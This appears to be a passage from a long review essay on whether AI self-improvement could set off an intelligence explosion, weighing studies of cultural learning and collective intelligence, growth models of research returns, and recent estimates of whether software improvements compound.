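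Yudkowsky challenges the third step by asking what general rule could support it. The rule can't be that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has, because in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed many centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days. He also asks why a rule would cover AI research but not Go.

One possible reason is that determining who won a game of Go takes little computation. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days. To check whether it has designed a better AI system, an AI system has to train and test the new one, which can take months and cost a great deal of money. The Go example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show that one machine could outdo civilisation at a task where every trial is expensive. AlphaGo Zero also depended on a research team and a large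 company's computers.

On the second step, MIRI's reply argues that the differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but people have reached the Moon. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the most intelligent person as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from the individual brain.

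Yudkowsky partly concedes the fourth step. He broadly agrees that recent science has progressed only steadily, which he blames on bureaucracy, but he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. (Steady progress from a growing number of researchers would mean that each is achieving less, and economists have measured this directly.) *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, a blog post (Boaz, 2017), takes a position between the two. Boaz agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but thinks that science has been accelerating, because its results provide better tools for doing science, and that a larger and faster simulated population of even average people would speed up discovery.

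### Toddlers, apes and lost skills

Experiments with apes can help separate individual ability from culture. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were physical, involving space, quantities, and cause and effect. Others were social, involving learning from others, communicating, and working out what others see or want.

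| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests, correct answers | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests, correct answers | 74% | 36% | 33% |

At that age, children were no better than chimpanzees at physical problems but about twice as good at social ones. Herrmann and her co-authors concluded that people have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that much of their other ability comes from using these skills to learn.

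The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unfair because the children sat with a parent and dealt with other humans, while the apes were captives dealing with another species. This could explain part of the difference on the social tests. It less easily explains the tie on the physical tests, where the same handicap should have put the chimpanzees behind.

Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) found that the tie doesn't last. They tested 48 children and 42 chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had hardly improved. Between those ages, children learn a great deal from other people and their brains grow a great deal, so either could explain the result.

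The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which groups lost cultural knowledge without losing any innate intelligence. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people in an isolated group of Inuit in northern Greenland. Their deaths left the group without the knowledge of how to make kayaks, bows and a type of fishing spear. The survivors knew that such things were possible and badly needed them, but could not reinvent them. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how.

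In Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 12,000 years ago, people gradually stopped making bone tools and fitted clothing. In a 2004 paper, Henrich used this case to illustrate a model of how populations gain and lose skills. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next model. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

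Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β measures how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is eight times β, a population needs about 1,700 learners to keep its skills from declining. If α is nine times β, because the skill is harder to copy, it needs about 4,500.

The Tasmanian case is controversial. Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that neither the archaeological record nor studies of recent hunter-gatherers support a general link between population and technology. The loss of fishing and warm clothing might have had other causes, such as changes in climate or diet. Laboratory evidence is cleaner. Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2013) had people learn an image-editing task from earlier participants, over ten "generations". By the end, the worst performer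 among those who learned from five people was better than the best among those who learned from one.

These findings support Chollet's first step and most of the third. Nobody could invent a modern computer from nothing in one lifetime. The findings also partly explain why people took so long to begin building AI, because the knowledge had to accumulate first. But chimpanzees also live in groups and have accumulated far less knowledge, so the findings don't show that individual ability is unimportant.

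### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

If the ability belongs to groups, it should be measurable in groups. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and negotiating over limited resources (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do on mental tests. A single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the differences in performance between groups.

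This factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the smartest member (0.19). It was more strongly correlated with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). It also tended to be higher in groups that shared the conversation more equally, with a correlation of −0.41 with unequal turn-taking.

Other researchers got very different results. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Equal turn-taking had no effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed several sets of data, including the original ones, and found little support for a general factor. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups.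 They found a general factor and reported that the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill.

We can learn little about building AI even from the original result. A correlation within a sample depends on how much its members vary. The groups all consisted of ordinary adults, so the studies cannot show what would happen if one group were far more intelligent than another. Most of the groups were also strangers who spent a few hours on tasks that a clever person could do alone. A research field has decades to build up knowledge, and accumulated knowledge is what mattered in Henrich's cases.

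Yudkowsky illustrates group intelligence with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI's reply attributes the result to the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard to combine many brains. This was only one game and one way to organise a group, and the players chose their moves by vote, so a good idea could lose to a popular one. Still, it shows that thousands of extra players may add little on a problem they can't divide between them.

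### More searchers and faster dogs

Adding more people may not help much on its own, because the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of factors that might matter. *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, an online essay, uses the example of finding out what determines how fast a sled goes down a hill. Before anyone knew any physics, the answer could have been the slope, the weight of the sled, the weather, or a blessing or curse on the hill.

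Suppose each factor is either present or absent, and only one combination gives the desired result. With 20 factors there are about a million combinations, which a village could work through. With 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30. If all eight billion people each tested one combination per second, they would need about five trillion years. Doubling the population would let them cover one more factor in the same time, and a population a thousand times larger could cover only ten more.

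People have solved many problems with more than 100 possible factors. They can't have done it by trying every combination, so somebody must have ruled out nearly all of them in advance. People have also done this in fields their ancestors never encountered, such as quantum physics. On this argument, individuals must have a general ability to find good ideas in unfamiliar territory, and a society can't supply it by adding more members who lack it.

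A culture can also search a huge number of combinations by keeping every partial improvement, much as Ashby's search through 10^2000 settings became easy once the searcher could set each part separately. Henrich describes people in the Colombian Amazon who make bitter manioc safe to eat by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. They don't know that the plant contains cyanide, and skipping a step may do no visible harm for years. Nobody had to work out the whole procedure, because generations could improve it a little at a time.

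So the search argument is sound only for problems where a partial solution is useless or looks no better than a failure. A society needs able individuals to solve those problems, but many people of modest ability can make a lot of progress on others if they copy one another accurately.

AI research seems to be partly of the second kind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Most of this came from many small improvements that add up, not from a few breakthroughs. Researchers can usually measure whether a small change helps. But someone still had to think of the breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

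Walsh makes the equivalent argument about speed with a fast-thinking dog, an idea he took from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He added that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which faster thinking may not replace. In a blind search, speed helps exactly as much as numbers do. A dog that thinks a million times faster can deal with about 20 more yes-or-no factors, since 2^20 is about a million, and that won't help it much at chess.

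Speed helps a mind more if it is already making progress. A researcher who has one good idea a year would have a thousand a year if they thought a thousand times faster, unless the ideas ran out or the experiments took too long. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an AI might also have better mental representations than people do, which would be a difference in quality as well as speed.

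In its reply, MIRI guesses that AI might progress 50 times as fast if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers ran no faster. If *s* is the share of research time spent waiting for experiments and other things that faster thinking can't shorten, the overall speed-up is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000). This is about 50 if *s* is 2 per cent, but only about five if *s* is 20 per cent. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to choose smaller experiments so that they wait less, which would help if small experiments were nearly as informative as large ones.

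### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Chollet that human intelligence belongs mainly to groups, but they think this makes an intelligence explosion more likely and that we are already in one. In their view, language, writing and bureaucracy each set off an earlier "intelligence explosion" by connecting people in a new way, without improving anyone's brain. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts within a system that was, in practice, more intelligent than he was, without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

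They think the idea that a single machine will raise itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". They instead expect a growing society of people and AI agents, in which an agent with a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy part of the task and combines the results.

Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning resembled a conversation between several people who questioned and corrected one another. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, this kind of conversation became more common, and encouraging it made the models more accurate.

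This is evidence that debate improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that the best reasoner has to be a society. The debate took place within a single model, so one could equally conclude that one mind can get the benefits of a group. The models were also trained on human writing, which is full of arguments, and they may have used the form of a conversation for that reason.

The historical argument also can't show that connecting minds without improving them would have been enough, because brains and social groups evolved together. Writing and bureaucracy did not improve human brains, but they spread only among animals that could already learn a language. Evans and colleagues mention that primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, a pattern the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found. Walsh uses the same pattern to argue for limits, because it implies that people can maintain only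 about 100 to 250 stable relationships.

### Three routes to improvement

Genewein and colleagues compare how people became more capable with how machines might. The colleagues include Legg and Hutter, who invented the universal intelligence measure.

| Route | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Changes in DNA, which are slow | Better code, training methods and chips, which developers or the systems themselves can change directly |
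| Cultural | Books, tools, education and science | Papers, software and other outputs that later systems can consult or learn from |
| Cooperative | Specialisation and the division of labour | Agents that specialise and exchange work |

They think that culture did the most to raise human ability in the recent past, followed by cooperation, because genetic evolution was too slow. To show how culture and cooperation differ, they argue that Einstein could not have produced general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with every physics book available. The equivalent of genetic evolution could matter much more for machines than it did for people, since nobody has to wait for a new generation to be born.

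Machines also have an advantage in learning from others, the skill that separated the toddlers from the apes. A child needs decades to learn what an expert knows, and much of that knowledge is lost when the expert dies. A copy of an AI system has everything the original learned, with no errors. In Henrich's formula, this would reduce α, the loss in copying, to almost zero, so even a small population would keep its skills and improve on them. In several comments on *How Smart Are Humans?*, readers use this argument against the post's suggestion that language gave people a large advantage that can happen only once. They reply that if better communication made people so powerful, machines that can copy whole minds should gain far more.

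Machines currently look weakest at cooperation. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation among AI agents is often superficial, because the agents are the same model with different instructions. They save time by working in parallel, but it isn't clear that they can do anything together that none could do alone.

For example, suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two research plans. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 are copies that make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 60 per cent of the time. The accuracy of a vote among real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they can start from different information and follow different lines of thought. The two makers in Alexander's theorem, who keep secrets from each other, are an extreme case of the same idea,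 because the benefit also depends on their knowing different things.

### Many copies of a human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, is growing about tenfold a year. If this continued for a decade, anyone who can run one AI system today could run ten billion, more than the number of people alive. The views in this debate lead to quite different expectations of what that many systems could do if each were about as intelligent as a person.

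| View | What many copies would do |
|---|---|
| Chollet | Contribute to civilisation as people do, with progress continuing at about the same steady pace |
| MIRI | Speed up AI research greatly, because they think faster and share information better than people |
| Boaz | Speed up discovery, as a larger and faster human population would |
| Walsh | Gain little from speed alone |
| Henrich's model | Keep and improve skills easily, but with each tenfold increase in numbers adding only a fixed amount per generation |
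| *How Smart Are Humans?* | Gain great power through numbers and speed, with growth limited by computing power and data |
| Evans and colleagues | Become far more capable together, if they have good institutions and keep working with people |
| Genewein and colleagues | Probably amount to superintelligence at a scale of millions or billions, unless coordination or resources hold them back |

Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They still find it hard to argue that billions of fast human-level systems would fall short of this standard. That conclusion depends on the systems working together well, which they call an open research question.

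"Human-level" can also mean different things. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, and the median person can't do AI research. At first, a billion copies of that person couldn't do it either, however fast they ran. But unlike Walsh's dog, they could study the subject, and once one of them had learned it, the others could copy what it knew.

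## Does research keep pace with its own difficulty? Growth models and data

Building a starting system would begin the improvement, but progress could still slow down. Better AI systems do more research, but they also use up the easier discoveries and leave the harder ones. An intelligence explosion would require the extra research to keep outweighing the added difficulty. Economists already had models of these two effects, because they occur in every field of research, and have applied them to AI since about 2025.

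### Deriving the condition

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let *R* be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Suppose that

growth rate of *S* = *R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much progress speeds up when research increases. If *a* were 1, doubling research would double the rate of progress, but *a* is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly the problems get harder as the software improves.

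While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them work on it. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *R* depends on *S*, since software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same machines. Putting *S* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *S* = *S*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*) = *S*^(*a* − *b*)

If *a* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates without outside help. If *a* is smaller, growth slows. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* = *a*/*b* exceeds 1.

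People can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research. When software and research both grow at steady rates, the extra research exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so *a* times the growth rate of research equals *b* times the growth rate of software. The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research is therefore *a*/*b*, which is *r*. So *r* is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

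Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.6, so that *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. Any number of doublings therefore takes less than about 15 times as long as the first. If *a* is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given level if the first doubling takes a year.

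| Improvement in software | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 11.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |
| About a trillionfold (40 doublings) | 14.0 years | 40 years | 209 years |

The difference is modest at first but enormous in the long run, so the cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few doublings.

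An *r* below 1 doesn't imply slow progress either, because people can keep adding computers. If research depends on software multiplied by computing power, and computing power grows steadily, software in the second case eventually grows four times as fast as computing power (*a*/(*b* − *a*) = 0.4/0.1 = 4). That growth would be fast, but its rate would stop rising, and would fall if people stopped adding computers.

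AI might also help to supply the computers. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider a wider loop in which AI speeds up other technologies and the production of goods as well as its own development. With *a* at 0.4, the loop would sustain itself if every 10 per cent improvement in software raised computing power by more than 2.5 per cent. This loop would be slower than one that runs on software alone, because factories take years to build.

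### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In most fields that economists have measured, *b* is well above zero. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It covers Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad cites its finding that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers maintained this rate of doubling only by spending far more on research.

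Thorstad also cites evidence from medicine and farming. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research increased eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an *r* of about five. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of chip research, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

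That didn't happen, because chips with twice as many transistors don't do twice as much chip research. The example shows only that rising difficulty by itself can't rule out an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on how the rise in difficulty compares with the extra research that each improvement makes possible.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours:

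1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the steps in a program but not the rest, the program can become at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
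5. Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

To show how strong the claim is, Thorstad cites a model from Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Extrapolating this kind of growth has misled people before. A 1960 paper fitted such a curve to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026.

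Thorstad then argues that the leading philosophical defences don't meet the burden of proof. Chalmers supported the proportionality condition by comparing Turing with an average person. He said a small difference in design ability had led Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. The comparison also equates intelligence with design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing computers.

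Bostrom argued that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. He expected this resistance to stay low for a while. For example, once people had emulated one brain, they could quickly simplify the program and emulate other brains. Thorstad finds such scenarios plausible, but points out that a few quick gains after a breakthrough don't show that the gains will continue.

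These criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom seem right to me. Neither philosopher measured *a* or *b*, and one example can't establish that *r* stays above 1 while software improves a millionfold.

The five general reasons are less conclusive. Thorstad says that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles. That is true, but in the growth equation the amount of research compounds over the same cycles, so the outcome still depends on how *a* compares with *b*. The physical limits apply mainly to chips, and a loop that improves software on existing computers doesn't need smaller transistors. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

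The fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the Elo rating used in chess is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Ord doubts there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. There is now at least one candidate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. The longest time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days counting only from 2023.

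But Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. The time horizon goes to infinity when a system becomes perfect at a particular kind of task, just as Hutter's alternative score goes to infinity when a system reaches perfection. Such a system might still be unable to learn from a few examples or think of anything new. Exponential growth in time horizons therefore meets Thorstad's request but doesn't show that intelligence in general is growing exponentially.

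### Estimates of *r*

Several economists have tried to measure *r* directly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly software has improved in several areas of AI with how quickly research effort has grown. Their estimates run from 1 to 4. Other estimates come from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, collects them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds one of his own.

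| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
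| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with either acceleration or slowdown.

The estimates may also all be too high. In the past, AI researchers gained computing power as well as colleagues, and they used some of it for experiments. If those experiments were responsible for much of the progress, research input grew faster than the number of researchers, and an estimate that counts only researchers overstates *r*. A software explosion would have to happen without the extra computers.

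### Computing power as a bottleneck

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research needs both thinking and computing power, that the two start out equally important, and that AI multiplies the amount of thinking by a thousand while computing power stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 270-fold. If it is 0.5, output doesn't even double, because the lack of computing power limits what the extra thinking can achieve.

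Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two models fitted to the same data gave opposite results. In one, researchers could make up for a lack of computing power. In the other, research needed researchers and computing power in nearly fixed proportions, which would stop a software explosion early.

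Ten years of data on four companies may be too little. The companies hired people and bought computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell what either would have achieved without the other. There is also no past case in which the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the computers stayed the same.

More efficient software could relieve the shortage by letting the same computers run more experiments, unless researchers have to test each idea on a model about as large as the best existing ones and those models keep growing.

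### Splitting *r* into capability and efficiency

The simple equation treats every improvement as adding more researchers of the same kind. Tadepalli separates two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from a given amount of computing power on those tasks. The feedback loop requires both to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks much faster, but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks.

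Each kind of improvement has its own *r*, and progress accelerates only if both exceed 1.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07, so each doubling of research makes AI slightly more than twice as efficient.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and who does them. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. He infers from the lengths of the 96 tasks behind METR's estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to increases in computing power, which a software explosion would not have.

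The next step uses the same reasoning as Thorstad's bottleneck. If AI can do 90 per cent of the work, research can go at most 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent the limit is 100 times. Tadepalli's main calculation also assumes that extra progress on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, which raises the limit at 90 per cent to about 370 times. The capability version of *r* is the number of times this limit doubles for each doubling of research. Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

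Tadepalli's estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. The capability interval is so wide mainly because the calculation multiplies several uncertain numbers together. The capability estimate also depends heavily on how far some tasks can make up for others. Changing that assumption alone lowers the estimate from 3.45 to about 1.35 if they can't do so at all, and raises it to about 8 at the most favourable value in Tadepalli's range.

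Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms become more efficient. The last column of the next table shows each estimated rate of improvement divided by the growth in research staff.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | *r* it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
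| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on the size of the training run | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first measure is the most relevant, because running models supplies AI researchers. But it is imprecise. It comes from a small number of models over about a year and a half, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. That range alone allows *r* to be anything from 0.5 to 2.2.

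The last measure comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold of this came from changes that help more in larger training runs, and everything else contributed only about 2.6-fold. If this is right, many past improvements in algorithms helped only because people kept buying more computers. A loop on a fixed stock of computers would then be much weaker than the other rows suggest.

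Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

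The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing which ideas to pursue, which could make an explosion more likely. The model counts better judgement only as doing the same task more efficiently.

### How short can each cycle become?

When *r* was 1.2, the equation predicted that the software would double infinitely many times within 15 years. That result assumes that every improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research.

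Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time", and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that it determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date. Infinitely many cycles must fit before that date, so they have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. How much each cycle adds hardly matters. If every cycle takes six months, the system's ability stays finite at any date, however fast it grows. If the cycles shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain per cycle makes its ability infinite by a finite date.

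The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how this could work. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole series finishes within four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some cycles, such as rewriting the software around a model, are already short, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades.

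A minimum generation time would rule out infinity but could still allow extraordinary growth. In the case where *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, suppose that each cycle produces one doubling and takes at least three months. The cycles reach that minimum after 20 doublings, a little over 11 years in, and the software then doubles four times a year. By the time the original equation reached infinity, the software would have doubled about 35 times and be about 34 billion times better.

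Ord expects an explosion to go through similar phases. Growth would first accelerate as machines took over the research and shortened the cycles, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and eventually level off. The ceiling could be well below the highest possible intelligence, for example if neural networks have limits that other designs don't, or if the first system lacked something it needed to go further.

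Accelerating growth is weak evidence about how the process will end. If an AI system's ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would still be finite at every future date. No finite run of data can show whether a process will keep exploding, because that depends on how the returns behave later.

### A threshold for the whole research system

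Good's argument suggests that self-improvement takes off when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) places the threshold in the whole research system, including its people, computers, tests and procedures. The calculation resembles Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, but it uses improvements in AI instead of ideas to determine whether one improvement leads to further improvements that are at least as large.

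The answer depends on three quantities: how much a better AI system could raise research productivity, what share of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system, and how much harder the next improvement has become. Burtsev multiplies the first two and divides by the third. If the result exceeds 1, improvements amplify one another. When none of the gain is lost and there is no delay, the result equals *r*.

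Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 12 per cent but makes further progress 8 per cent harder. If the laboratory realises only half of the potential gain, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect dies away. If better testing lets the laboratory realise 80 per cent, the ratio is 9.6/8, or 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 even though the AI is no more intelligent than before.

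In the simplest version of the model, extra money and computers speed up progress without affecting this number, so rapid progress is not evidence that the threshold has been passed. A system could also pass it without anyone noticing, because amplification is slow at first. If the number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, its effect takes at least 1.9 years to double.

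Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them could alone. For example, each improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, which reads its papers and hires its staff. The total of 1.1 is above the threshold of one, so improvements amplify across the pair, but each laboratory alone would reach only 0.7.

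In Burtsev's scenarios, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence is 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. These figures illustrate how the model behaves and aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the three quantities and Burtsev chose values that would produce different outcomes. In every main scenario where the threshold is crossed, it is later crossed back in the other direction, because research gets harder as an approach nears its limit. A new approach could start the process again.

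If Burtsev is right, progress can become self-reinforcing before people build a machine that can replace them. They could supply the judgement that AI lacks while AI does the rest. Human ability would still matter, because slow human review lowers the share of gains that gets through.

### Naam's estimate and the objections to it

Ramez Naam, a usually optimistic technology writer, thinks the existing loop is far too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists that, according to METR (2026), presents a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research.

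*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sums up Naam's case in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of research. Each increase in its ability speeds up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. And there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

Naam's figure seems to conflict with estimates of *r* near or above 1, but both could be correct. The derivation of *r* assumed that AI does all the research, so that doubling *S* doubles *R*. While people still do the steps that limit the pace of research, doubling *S* may raise *R* by only 10 or 15 per cent. Even with an *r* of 1.2, the loop would then have only about an eighth to a fifth of the strength needed for an explosion. It would strengthen as AI took over more of the work. Measuring the loop today is therefore a poor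 guide to its strength after full automation, though the result does count against the idea that an explosion is already under way.

The fourth point quickly became outdated. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, and that METR came to a similar conclusion in November about work inside Anthropic. But Garicano and Imas also found that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding supports Naam's second and third points and fits either value of *r*, because spending also grew.

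Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become as good at AI research as the best people, because it is already very good at mathematics, and in both fields a system can check its results and practise thousands of times. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he gives the example of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is easy to measure and improves as models get better in general. Other possible measures are how quickly a system masters a new video game and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

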